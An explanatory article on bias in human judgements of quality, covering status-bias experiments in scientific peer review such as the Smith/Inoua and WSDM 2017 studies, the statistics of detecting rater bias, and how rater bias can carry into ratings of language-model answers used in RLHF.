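# Bias in human judgements of quality: peer review and the rating of AI outputs

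## Bias, noise and how each is measured

Scientists score one another's papers, and journals and conferences accept or reject papers largely on those scores. Paid annotators and ordinary users rate the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developers use the ratings to rank models and train new ones. A rater is anyone who scores or ranks work in either setting. Raters respond to quality, but also to cues. A cue is a visible feature, such as a famous name, a label or length, that can affect a rating without being part of the quality being rated.

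Bias is a shift in ratings in the same direction across raters or cases. Noise is scatter between ratings of the same work, and it averages out with more raters. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the same distinction between systematic and random error, and warns that ignoring either can undermine later analysis even when raters agree closely.

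### Rating papers and rating model answers

A conference review begins when authors submit a full paper. Reviewers often bid first, marking the papers they would like to read, and the organisers then assign several reviewers to each paper. Each reviewer writes a report and gives a score. In single-blind review, reviewers see the authors' names but authors do not see the reviewers' names. In double-blind review, neither group sees the other's names. At NIPS 2016, a large machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, 3,242 reviewers wrote 13,674 reviews of 2,425 papers, or between five and six reviews per paper, according to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017).

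Reviewers then read one another's reports and may revise their scores. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) cites several studies of grant panels in which disagreement fell sharply after discussion. This does not necessarily mean that judgement improved, since reviewers also converge when they defer to a confident colleague, and scores are no longer independent once reviewers have discussed them. An area chair then reads the reviews and recommends or makes the decision to accept or reject the paper. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) reports that at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, most papers are clear accepts or clear rejects based on their scores, and the area chair uses discretion to decide the rest.

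Raters judge model answers in one of two formats. In the first, they give scores, much as reviewers do. For *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained annotators scored each answer on several dimensions, and the researchers took the mean. All three agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, averaged only 0.28. The researchers attributed the low value partly to lopsided scores, because raters often agree by chance when most answers get the same score.

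In the second format, preference rating, the rater sees two or more answers to the same question and picks the best. Statistical models such as Elo and Bradley-Terry, both of which appear in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, turn many such wins and losses into a strength score for each competitor. Preference ratings are also used to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns to predict which answer people would prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well with it. A distortion in the ratings may survive both steps. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises this possibility for raters whose condition changes while they work.

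### One model for both

A single equation covers both settings:

*rating = quality + (weight × cue) + rater's offset + noise*

Quality is what the rating should measure, in the same units. The cue is a number that records the feature, such as 1 if a famous name appears on the paper and 0 if not, or the number of words in an answer. The weight is how many points each unit of the cue adds at equal quality, averaged over raters, and it can be negative. The offset is how generous or severe a particular rater usually is. Noise is everything else, including slips and haste but also honest differences in expertise and taste.

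The equation joins two models that researchers have mostly used separately. *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014) describes how the NIPS organisers modelled that year's scores using quality, offset and noise, then gave area chairs the corrected scores alongside the raw ones. Offsets matter because reviewers can be miscalibrated, meaning that they use the same scale differently. In an example from *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (2021), a lenient reviewer may give 8 out of 10 to a paper that a strict one gives 2. For AI output, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a closely related model, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of summaries. In this model, the log-odds of a summary getting the next higher mark equal its quality, minus the rater's severity, minus the difficulty of the dimension, minus a threshold for that mark.

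Neither of those equations has a term for a cue, but *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) discusses one that does. In it, the log-odds of an "accept" recommendation depend on a submission's true score and on a property of its authors, such as a post at a top university. Bias means that the weight on this property is not zero.

Averaging the ratings of many people preserves the full effect of quality, and also that of the weighted cue if every rater sees it. Noise varies independently from one rating to the next, so it partly cancels. With *n* raters, the standard deviation of the average noise is that of a single rating divided by the square root of *n*. A rater's offset, or severity, does not shrink however many papers that person scores, but if organisers assign papers at random, differences in severity between raters cancel in the same way as noise. Severity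 that all raters share does not cancel, but it shifts every paper's score equally and so does not change the ranking.

Suppose paper A has a quality of 6.0 and a famous author whose name adds 0.5 points to each rating, while paper B has a quality of 6.3 and no bonus. Noise has a standard deviation of 1.5, and offsets are zero. B is the better paper, but the expected ratings are 6.5 for A and 6.3 for B. With four raters per paper, each average has a standard deviation of 0.75, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 1.06, and A scores higher about 57% of the time. With 400 raters per paper, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.11 but A's expected lead is still 0.2, so A scores higher about 97% of the time.

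| Raters per paper | A outranks B, with the name bonus | A outranks B, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 39% |
| 40 | 72% | 19% |
| 400 | 97% | 0.2% |

In the right-hand column extra raters do what people hope for. In the middle column they make the wrong ranking nearly certain.

The noise in this example is somewhat large but plausible. For the 2014 conference, which scored papers from 1 to 10, *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2021) gives fitted variances of 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for offsets and 1.27 for noise, so the noise had a standard deviation of about 1.1. An individual reviewer's opinion affected a score about as much as the paper did. However, "quality" in that fit is only what a paper's reviewers have in common, so it would include half a point that all of them added for a famous name.

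Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not remove bias. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which concerns language models that act as raters, acknowledges that in any test that uses human ratings as its reference, a model that repeats the humans' errors will agree with them and so score well. There is also no single human average. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different pools of annotators disagree considerably on individual items, so a larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of the average of its own pool.

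### Two ways to detect a bias

A cleaner way to measure bias is to vary the cue at random while keeping the work fixed. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) did this for evaluations of peer reviews at NeurIPS 2022, in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. They padded ten reviews by hand, repeating the summary under other headings or copying in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding substance. They then randomly assigned 458 evaluators to the original or the padded version. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for the narrower question of whether the review covered everything it should.

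Nobody needed to know how good the ten reviews were. Both versions of each review had the same substance, so its quality cancels when one version's rating is subtracted from the other's, and random assignment balanced differences between evaluators on average. The remaining difference estimates the weight times the cue. An experiment that sends out one manuscript under either a Nobel laureate's name or an unknown author's uses the same logic.

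An experiment that changes one feature while keeping the work fixed measures the difference in scores, but it doesn't establish the correct score. If a paper gets 7 with a famous name and 6 without, the true value might be 7, 6 or neither. It is also easier to keep the work fixed when changing a name than when changing length, since added repetition may annoy some readers and help others. Tests with artificially padded reviews also provide little evidence about reviews that are long because their writers had more to report, which may well be better reviews. Raters would still be giving weight to length in that case, but relying on it would lead them to the wrong judgement less often.

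Researchers often cannot randomise the cue, so they must compare existing ratings while controlling for other differences. Goldberg and colleagues also used this method to test whether authors prefer reviews that recommend accepting their papers. They compared authors' ratings of favourable and unfavourable reviews of their own work, controlling for length, each author's number of accepted and rejected papers, and the quality of the review as judged by people other than the authors. Authors rated the reviews recommending rejection 1.4 points lower. A gap that large makes bias the most likely explanation, but authors know their papers better than anyone, and some may have spotted misreadings that outsiders missed.

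Observational studies of bias can use thousands of real decisions with real stakes, but they have to control for quality with a stand-in, such as reviewers' scores. Any difference they find may therefore reflect quality that the stand-in missed. Ibrahim and colleagues make this point about area chairs. If papers with equal scores fare differently depending on where their authors work, the chair may have been swayed by the affiliation, or may have read the paper and the authors' reply and noticed merits that the scores left out. Later citations can't settle the question neutrally, because they measure attention as well as quality.

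Even an unbiased measure of quality is misleading as a control if it is noisy. Suppose that papers from famous laboratories are 0.6 points better on average and that raters have no bias. An analyst controls for quality using an earlier score, but half the variation in that score among papers from similar places is noise. The regression then adjusts for only half of the true difference, and the other 0.3 points look exactly like a bonus for the laboratory's name.

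Stelmakh and colleagues examined the statistical test used in a conference experiment. The organisers had split the reviewers at random into those who saw authors' names and those who did not, as Tomkins and Heavlin explain in *Understanding Bias in Peer Review* (2017). Names were not randomly assigned to papers, however, and authors at top universities may write better ones. The test used the average score from the reviewers who did not see names as its measure of true quality. In simulations with no bias, a test of this kind, set to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time, could raise one half the time or more, and larger samples made the problem worse. Stelmakh and colleagues did not claim that the biases in the real experiment were absent. They proposed comparing the two groups of reviewers directly, without first estimating true quality.

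### Fame, first impressions and inference

Sociologists and psychologists had described why a cue might change a judgement long before these experiments. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown scientists too little for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. It is broader than status bias, which is rating the same work higher because its author or institution is prominent. Merton was mostly concerned with credit after publication, for joint papers and for discoveries that several people make independently.

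Merton touched on refereeing with a story about Lord Rayleigh. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science once rejected one of Rayleigh's papers when his name was missing from it, then found merit in it after learning that he was the author. Merton knew this was weak evidence, and wrote that how often such things happened was a matter of "anecdote and heavily motivated gossip."

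His account of why readers attend to names has held up better. Scientists have far more to read than they can manage, so they look for signs of what deserves their time, and an author's strong record is a sensible one to use. They then read the famous author's paper more carefully and so get more out of it, which seems to confirm that they chose well.

The halo effect works inside a single judge's head. Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, noticed that when supervisors at two industrial firms rated employees on intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability, the marks for any one man were suspiciously alike. He concluded that a general feeling about the man had coloured each separate judgement. Correlation alone cannot establish this, because good qualities may really go together, and Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, therefore ran an experiment.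 They showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same instructor, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version liked him more, as one would expect, and also found his looks, mannerisms and accent more appealing. When 34 other students watched the films without sound, they rated his looks and mannerisms almost identically in both. (The silent films could not check the accent.)

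Most students denied that liking had influenced their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that the instructor's looks and accent had made them like him less. If that is typical, asking raters whether a cue influenced them is a poor way to find out. The finding also matters for review forms and annotation guidelines that ask for separate marks on several criteria, because one person's five high marks may all reflect a single favourable impression.

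None of this shows why a rater is biased. Someone who marks down a paper from an obscure university may dislike or look down on such places, regardless of the paper's quality. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. Or the rater may have nothing against the university but believe that its papers tend to be weaker, and so treat the affiliation as evidence of quality. This is statistical discrimination, whether or not the belief is accurate.

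Favouring papers from famous institutions can even be rational for a rater working alone. Suppose these papers average 6.5 and the rest average 6.0, and the noise in one reading is as large as the real spread of quality among papers within each group, roughly as in the NeurIPS estimates. A rater whose own reading puts a paper at 6.2 will make the smallest errors, on average, by reporting the midpoint between that reading and the group's average, which is 6.35 if the paper comes from a famous institution and 6.1 if it doesn't. The same text then receives scores 0.25 points apart, even though the rater bears no ill will. If 400 raters do this, the gap remains in their average score, although the average of their unadjusted readings would have been enough to determine the paper's quality without considering the institution.

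Randomly swapping the names would reveal that gap but not its cause. Comparing how papers fare later does not always identify the cause either because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, accurate statistical discrimination may leave no trace in those outcomes. Double-blind review still forbids such discrimination, because the reviewer's job is to judge the paper. If the name stays hidden, the reviewer can neither act on prejudice nor use the name to infer the paper's quality.

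## The same manuscript under a Nobel laureate's name and an unknown author's

Vernon Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, and by the end of 2021 he had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar. Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute at Chapman University in California, had 42. They wrote a theoretical paper on why markets are unstable when people can buy goods to resell them, and submitted it to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used this paper to measure status bias. The journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it under Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Smith, Inoua and the editor who signed the invitations all co-authored the study.

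### How the experiment worked

The researchers listed more than 5,500 people who had recently published in one of 29 finance journals and divided them into five groups, randomising by institution so that colleagues who compared notes would have seen the same thing. In three groups, the invitation email gave the paper's title and abstract but no author. Reviewers who agreed then received a manuscript that named Inoua, Smith or no one, depending on their group. In the other two groups, the email and manuscript both named Inoua or both named Smith. The name always carried the label "corresponding author", which was true and left open whether there were others. Reviewers could not find the authors by searching for the paper, because Smith and Inoua had not posted or presented any draft.

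Before opening the manuscript, reviewers learned that their reports would help the editor decide and be used in a study of peer review. They did not learn what the study was testing. About four in five consented, and 534 sent in reports, for which the journal offered its usual $50.

Huber and colleagues registered their hypotheses, target sample and main tests before running the experiment. With five groups, four possible recommendations and six further questions about the paper, researchers who chose their tests afterwards could probably have found an impressive result by luck. Huber and colleagues predicted that Smith's name would help and Inoua's would hurt, each compared with no name. The registered test compared the full spread of recommendations. They added the comparison of rejection rates later, and it showed an effect in the same direction.

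| Name in the invitation | Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| None | Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| Inoua | Inoua | 114 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 4% |
| Smith | Smith | 107 | 19% | 30% | 36% | 15% |

### A bonus for fame and a penalty for obscurity

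Among reviewers with anonymous invitations, the rejection rate was 43 percentage points lower for the version under Smith's name than for the one under Inoua's. The anonymous version was needed to tell whether reviewers were generous to Smith, hard on Inoua, or both. Compared with that version, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 26 points and Inoua's raised it by 17, which suggests that reviewers were both.

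At the favourable end of the scale, the bonus for Smith's name is much easier to see than the penalty for Inoua's. Over 20% of reviewers would have accepted Smith's version as it stood, against just under 2% for the anonymous version and 2% for Inoua's. Acceptances could hardly fall further under Inoua's name, because almost no one accepted the anonymous version. The share recommending either "accept" or "minor revision" was 59% for Smith's version, 24% for the anonymous one and 10% for Inoua's.

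These differences grow when an editor consults more than one reviewer. Suppose the editor asks two and rejects the paper if either recommends rejection. The paper then passes the first round 60% of the time under Smith's name, 27% with no name and 12% under Inoua's. At this journal, 93% of the papers given a first-round "revise" decision between 2018 and 2020 were later published.

Reviewers also answered six standard questions, such as whether the information was new and whether the data supported the conclusions. Smith's name raised the ratings on all six, while Inoua's lowered them significantly on three. One question asked whether the figures and tables were appropriate, which reviewers could judge by looking at them. An author's track record is reasonable evidence about things a reviewer can't easily check, such as whether a long derivation contains a mistake, but poor evidence about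 a figure on the page. The shift on that question looks more like Thorndike's halo effect than careful inference, although Huber and colleagues say their data can't establish the mechanism. They think flattery is unlikely because the authors would never learn who wrote which report.

Separating the laureate's bonus from the unknown author's penalty assumes that the anonymous version is neutral. A reviewer who sees no name may still imagine an author, perhaps a typical contributor to the journal, and both effects are then relative to that imagined author.

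### Who agrees to review

Reviewers can decline, and the name may affect who does. If Smith's name attracts admirers who then praise the paper, the favourable reports reflect who agreed to review rather than a change in anyone's judgement. Huber and colleagues therefore based their main comparison on the three groups with anonymous invitations. These reviewers agreed before they knew whose paper it was, so those who opened Smith's version should resemble, on average, those who opened Inoua's. Some could still have dropped out after seeing the name, but between 21% and 23% of consenting reviewers in each group failed to send a report, and rates this similar can't explain much of the difference between the groups' reports.

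The other two groups show how a name affects willingness to review. Among people who answered the email, 38.5% agreed when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Compared with the anonymous invitation, the increase for Smith is statistically significant, but the decrease for Inoua is not. The increase for Smith still deserves some caution, because acceptance rates in the three anonymous groups ranged from 27.9% to 35.4% even though they received identical emails, a spread almost as wide as the increase.

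Reviewers who knew from the start that the paper was Inoua's recommended rejection 52% of the time, against 65% among those who learned his name after agreeing to review. Huber and colleagues attribute this to self-selection, but harsh reviewers staying away can't fully explain the gap. Invitations that named Inoua were accepted only about 7% less often than anonymous ones. Even if all the missing reviewers would have recommended rejection, losing them would have lowered the rate only from 65% to about 63%. Either his name attracted different reviewers, or seeing it early changed how they read the paper, or the gap is partly due to chance (which alone would produce one this large about 3% of the time).

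In ordinary single-blind review, the invitation may name the author. When it did, Inoua's rejection rate was 52%, against 48% with no name. Huber and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from zero, and their sample was too small to measure it well. Smith's advantage did not shrink. The 65% figure is therefore good evidence that an unknown name affects judgement, but it probably overstates the disadvantage an unknown author faces at a single-blind journal.

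Editors who hide names can no longer attract reviewers with a famous one, though the effect may be small. *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews* reports that after the Finnish Medical Journal switched to double-blind review in 2017, 66% of invitations led to a report, compared with 67% before. This was a before-and-after comparison at a single journal, and few of its authors were probably as famous as Smith.

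### One paper and one laureate

Huber and colleagues had hundreds of reviewers but only one manuscript, so their small p-values don't measure how the effect varies between papers. Nearly half the reviewers rejected the anonymous version, and a name can change the most verdicts when reviewers are that divided. If 95% of reviewers would reject a paper whoever wrote it, even a laureate's name could sway only the remaining 5%. Smith is also an extreme case. Most authors whom reviewers recognise are well known within a subfield but have no Nobel prize, and the experiment doesn't show how much smaller the bonus would be for them.

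Huber and colleagues note that racial discrimination could also have contributed to the difference in reviews, because Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith is light-skinned. Reviewers would have had to look Inoua up to know this, or guess it from his name. Both men worked at the same institute, so affiliation cannot explain the difference, but the experiment also cannot show how much a prestigious affiliation helps.

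### Two earlier tests

Kanu Okike and colleagues published a similar experiment in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016. They fabricated a manuscript about communication and safety during surgery, planted five subtle errors in it and sent it to reviewers for *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. Some reviewers saw it under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, both at prominent institutions, according to HealthDay's *Reviewers more likely to accept single blind manuscripts* (2016). These reviewers returned 62 reports, and those who saw no names returned 57.

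In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), Okike said that reviewers who saw the famous names recommended acceptance 19 percentage points more often. They also gave higher marks in all eight categories, by about one point out of ten, and the difference was significant in seven. Okike added that several randomised studies in the 1990s had found no such bias, and that most medical journals used single-blind review on the assumption that it was fair.

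His comparison corresponds to Smith's version against the anonymous one, so the 19 points measure only a bonus for prestige. Huber and colleagues object that without a version under little-known names, part of the gap might come from blinding itself, if reviewers are harsher on any anonymous manuscript. Their own data make this less worrying, since Inoua's version did worse than the anonymous one. Another limitation is that the journal told reviewers a study would take place in the coming year and let them opt out, as Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports.

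The planted errors allow a rough check on Merton's idea that scientists read famous authors more carefully. If he was right, reviewers who saw the names should have caught more of the five errors. They did not, but both groups found fewer than one on average, so the test could hardly have detected a difference.

Peters and Ceci's 1982 study is better known but much weaker. They took 12 articles that prominent psychology journals had published 18 to 32 months earlier, replaced the authors' names and prestigious departments with invented ones, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine after review. Peters and Ceci thought this suggested bias against the new affiliations.

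Huber and colleagues list several objections. Peters and Ceci changed the author and the institution together, and the new institutions were fictitious and non-academic as well as less prestigious. The articles may also have seemed less original by the time they were resubmitted. The most damaging objection is that the study had no control group. Every article in it had already been accepted once, and if acceptance depends partly on luck, most would fail a second time under any name. A journal that accepted 20% of papers at random, without any bias, would reject at least eight of nine resubmissions about 44% of the time.

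### A survey that found almost nothing

Not every experiment finds a status effect. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports a preregistered survey in which 4,147 scientists from six disciplines, including astronomy, psychology and public health, each rated one abstract. Scientists in the same discipline read the same text, but the author's stated affiliation was either a famous American university such as Harvard or Stanford, a lower-status American university, or a lower-status university in another country. Participants scored the abstract on originality, credibility, significance and clarity, for a total between 4 and 20.

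The affiliation made almost no difference. With all six disciplines combined, the 99% confidence intervals ran from −0.26 to 0.28 points, or at most about 0.11 standard deviations in either direction. In the same units, Smith's bonus was roughly 0.8 and Inoua's penalty roughly 0.4. Two of the 36 comparisons within disciplines were significant, about as many as chance would produce. In one of them, political scientists were less willing to give a conference slot to the abstract from a famous university, the opposite of a prestige bias. Results were similar among participants who passed a check that they had noticed the affiliation, so inattention doesn't explain the finding.

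Among other differences from Huber's experiment, the survey's participants read only an abstract. But an abstract is less reliable evidence of quality than a full paper, so a rater who treats the author's identity as evidence should, if anything, rely more on that identity.

A more likely explanation is that reviewers can infer more from a person's name than from an institution's. Thousands of researchers work at Harvard, and their papers vary widely, so an affiliation there is weak evidence about any one paper. A reviewer who knows Smith's earlier work has much more specific evidence. But institutions can matter too. In a computer-science conference experiment covered in the next section, reviewers who saw authors' names were more favourable to papers from top universities.

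Stakes and workload may also matter. Ross and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance*, studied submissions to the American Heart Association's annual meeting. Reviewers saw names and institutions in 2000 and 2001, but not in the following years. According to the survey's summary of the results, showing the names raised acceptance more for American abstracts than for foreign ones, and more for prestigious American institutions than for others. As in the survey, these reviewers judged abstracts, but their decisions were real. However, the study compared different years, so the submissions may also have changed.

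The survey also asked people to read a single abstract with care, so they did not face the overload that, in Merton's account, makes scientists rely on names. The survey's authors acknowledge that effects could be larger in real reviewing, and that their data would not capture scientists who skip work from obscure places. They also had low response rates and could not rule out that some participants guessed the purpose and answered to look fair. Their result is good evidence that an unfamiliar university does little harm when someone reads attentively and nothing depends on the answer, and it is compatible with a laureate having a large advantage.

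### Authors in China and the trouble with observed gaps

Outside experiments, acceptance rates can differ widely between groups of authors. Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals*, analysed 110,303 manuscripts submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. *Science* accepted 8.3% of papers whose corresponding author worked in the United States or Canada, and 2.5% of those whose corresponding author worked in China. The University of Vermont's press release, *New Study Reveals Editorial Trends at Top Science Journals* (2026), describes the second group as authors "originally from China", but the figure is based on where they worked.

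Zhang and colleagues compared different papers, not the same manuscript sent from both Beijing and Boston. The disadvantage remained after they adjusted for topic, number of authors, institutional prestige and the gender of authors and editors, but they had no measure of quality apart from the journals' own evaluations. They suggest that incentives to publish in high-impact journals, such as China's past programme of publication bounties, may have led authors there to submit work regardless of whether it was suitable. If so, even an unbiased editor would accept a smaller share of their submissions.

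Zhang and colleagues then used the original records, with names, to compare authors by surname. Among corresponding authors with Chinese surnames, those in China did worse than those in the United States. Among authors in the United States, those with Chinese surnames did worse than the rest. Both patterns held at nearly every step of review at both journals. Bounties in China are a less convincing explanation for the second pattern, because these authors worked in the United States. But surnames were not randomly assigned either, so the groups may differ in ways not recorded in the data. Zhang and colleagues suggest unmeasured seniority as a possible reason for the small gender gap they found, and it could matter here too.

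Comparing the two stages of review does not resolve the question. Editors at *Science* first decide which papers to send to reviewers, often with advice from a board of outside scientists, and make a final decision after the reviews arrive. The advantage of the most prestigious institutions shrank to about a third of its size between the first decision and the second, while the disadvantage of authors in China did not change significantly. If editors had held papers from China to a higher standard at the first stage, the papers that passed should have been unusually good and done better at the second. They did no better, which could mean that the first decision was fair or that the same bias affected both.

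Comparing papers reviewed with and without names does not help much if authors choose which they get. *Uptake and outcome of manuscripts in Nature journals by review model* (2018) covers journals that offer this choice. Among papers sent to reviewers with the names visible, the journals accepted 49% from the most prestigious group of institutions and 41% from the least prestigious. With names hidden, the figures were 37% and 23%, a wider gap. This is weak evidence that prestigious institutions send better papers, because only 30 of the 2,025 reviewed papers from the top group (1.5%) used double-blind review, against 6.3% in the bottom group, and the authors who chose it may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* reports that when a physics publisher encouraged authors to remove their names, first authors with more citations were less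 likely to do it. Huber's results suggest a good reason for their reluctance, since a famous author who hides their name gives up the advantage it brings.

Zhang and colleagues propose that journals choose at random which submissions to anonymize. They estimate that anonymizing about a third of one year's submissions to *Science* would be enough to detect effects of prestige, country or team size on the board's ratings, even if the true effects were half as large as their regressions suggest.

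## Reviewing with and without authors' names: a conference and a telescope

The organisers of WSDM, an annual computer-science conference on web search and data mining, had already run a similar experiment in 2017, although they randomised reviewers instead of papers. WSDM had always used single-blind review, and the programme chairs had to decide whether to hide authors' names. Past research was little help, because the controlled trials came from journals, where reviewers don't bid for papers, and conferences that had switched systems could only compare one year with another. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes the chairs' experiment.

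### Two reviewers with names, two without

The chairs split 242 reviewers at random into two equal groups. One group saw authors' names and affiliations in the reviewing system, and the other saw neither. Each paper went to two reviewers from each group. Both groups read the same anonymous PDFs, so some reviewers in the first group may have paid little attention to the names, which would make the measured effects too small.

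The chairs set themselves two ethical rules: taking part should not change any paper's chance of acceptance, and they would not lie to anyone. Under the first rule, they could not have some papers reviewed with authors' names and others without, because authors could reasonably complain about the condition their paper was assigned. The rule also required them to end the experiment before deciding which papers to accept. Once the reviews were in, everyone saw the names and discussed the papers as usual. The results therefore cover reviewers' recommendations for 500 papers, not the final decisions.

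Reviewers bid for papers before reading them, and those who could see authors' names bid for 19.9 papers on average, against 24.9 for those who could not. (Tomkins and colleagues call this a drop of 22%, although these averages imply 20%.) Reviewers who saw names also favoured papers from prominent institutions. After adjusting for how many bids each reviewer made and how popular each paper was with blind bidders, the odds of a bid were 1.13 times as high for papers from top universities and 1.17 times as high for papers from top companies. Papers by famous authors did not clearly attract more bids.

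To analyse the reviews, Tomkins and colleagues had to separate the effect of a name from the effect of a good paper. They fitted a logistic regression to the recommendations of reviewers who saw names:

*log-odds of a favourable recommendation = constant + (0.80 × quality) + (weight × cue), summed over the cues*

A favourable recommendation was "accept" or "strong accept". They measured quality as the average rating from the paper's two blind reviewers, scaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. If reviewers who see names recommend papers from Google more often than the blind ratings predict, the weight for top companies reflects the difference. The table converts the main weights into odds ratios.

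| Cue | Papers | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Equivalent change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author at a top company | 90 | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 | +0.92 standard deviations |
| Famous author | 81 | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 | +0.61 |
| Top university | 135 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 | +0.57 |
| At least one female author | 219 | 0.78 | 0.55 to 1.11 | −0.31 |

A paper with a 30% chance of a favourable recommendation would have a 41% chance if it had a famous author, 40% if it came from a top university and 47% if it came from a top company. "Famous" meant having at least three earlier WSDM papers and at least 100 publications overall, which is much easier to achieve than a Nobel prize. The top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! and Facebook. The confidence intervals for the odds ratios are wide, and the one for famous authors only just excludes 1, which would mean no effect.

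Reviewers gave almost the same average score with names (−2.07) as without (−1.90), on a scale from −6 to 6. Seeing names did not make them more generous overall, so the higher scores that prominent authors received when named were probably offset by lower scores for everyone else.

The authors report no statistically significant effect of gender in their own data, including when they counted only papers with a female first author or a majority of women. They then considered their estimate alongside others from earlier research and concluded that the effect against female authors is significant in aggregate. This second claim deserves less confidence than the first, because seven of the 11 estimates they list come from a single study of journals, and one of those seven pools the other six. Several are also before-and-after comparisons. For example, one journal published more papers with female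 first authors after it began hiding names, but critics replied that similar journals that had changed nothing saw the same rise.

The authors recommended that future chairs strongly consider double-blind review, and WSDM adopted it from 2018.

### A test that can report bias where there is none

The regression relies on blind reviewers for its measure of quality, and that measure is noisy. Such noise caused the false alarms in the simulations by Stelmakh and colleagues described earlier. The real blind reviewers at WSDM agreed less than the simulated ones, with a correlation of 0.38 rather than 0.6.

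This correlation allows a rough estimate of how much noise in the ratings could affect the results. The average of two such ratings has a reliability of (2 × 0.38) / 1.38, or 0.55, so nearly half the variation in the measure of quality is noise, and controlling for it removes only about half of a true difference between groups. For noise to explain the whole top-university effect, blind reviewers would have had to rate papers from those universities about 0.6 standard deviations higher than other papers. For top companies the figure is about 0.9, which makes the company effect the hardest to attribute to noise. Gaps of either size are possible but would be surprising. A more plausible gap of 0.3 would account for nearly half of the university effect, and the remainder would no longer be statistically significant.

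Stelmakh and colleagues also identified problems that would remain even if the blind ratings were perfect. The regression assumes that log-odds rise linearly with quality. If they rise with the cube of quality, and prominent authors write better papers, the weight on prominence will reflect some of the resulting error. The test also treats every review as independent, although reviews by the same person reflect that person's habits.

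Two more problems come from the way papers reached reviewers. If some lenient reviewers like to read famous authors, they will bid for those authors' papers, and get them, when names are visible. When names are hidden, they will bid by topic, and their leniency will be spread over all the papers. Famous authors will then score higher with names visible, even if no reviewer is swayed by a name while judging a paper. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledged this possibility. Hiding names during bidding would not fully solve the problem, because conferences use algorithms to match reviewers to papers on similar subjects, and running one separately for each group can give the same paper different kinds of reviewer in each.

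Stelmakh and colleagues' alternative requires no measure of quality. It starts from pairs of reviewers who read the same paper, one who saw the authors' names and one who didn't, and uses each reviewer only once. In their disagreement test, analysts keep only the pairs in which one reviewer recommended acceptance and the other rejection. If names have no effect, either reviewer is equally likely to be the favourable one, however good the paper is. The analysts then compare how often the reviewer who saw names was the favourable one for papers from, say, top universities and for all other papers. If the rate is much higher for the first group, they shuffle the results between the groups many times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

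A second test, the counting test, uses all the pairs. For each of the two groups of papers, it subtracts the acceptance rate among reviewers who did not see names from the rate among those who did. It then compares the two differences.

The choice between the tests matters if visible names make reviewers kinder or harsher to every paper, whoever wrote it. The counting test is reliable if this shift changes each paper's chance of acceptance by the same number of percentage points, and the disagreement test is reliable if it multiplies each paper's odds of acceptance by the same factor. Stelmakh and colleagues proved that no test can be reliable in both cases, so analysts have to make an assumption about how reviewers behave.

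They also changed the order of events so that all reviewers bid without seeing authors' names. The organisers then assign two reviewers to a paper, and only then choose at random which of the two will see the names. This prevents bidding and the matching algorithm from making the two groups of reviewers differ systematically.

The safer test uses less data. WSDM had 121 reviewers in each group, so it could have supplied at most 121 pairs, and fewer in which the two disagreed, whereas the original regression drew on almost 1,000 reviews. At a single conference of that size, the safer test could easily miss a moderate bias.

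### An economics journal and a machine-learning conference

Randomising papers instead of reviewers avoids the need to measure quality, because good and bad papers end up in both groups in similar proportions. The *American Economic Review* did this with 1,498 submissions between 1987 and 1989, sending some to referees with the authors' names and some without. Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, found that referees were more critical and acceptance rates lower when names were hidden, and that this pattern did not differ significantly between male and female authors. A general shift like this complicates the choice of test.

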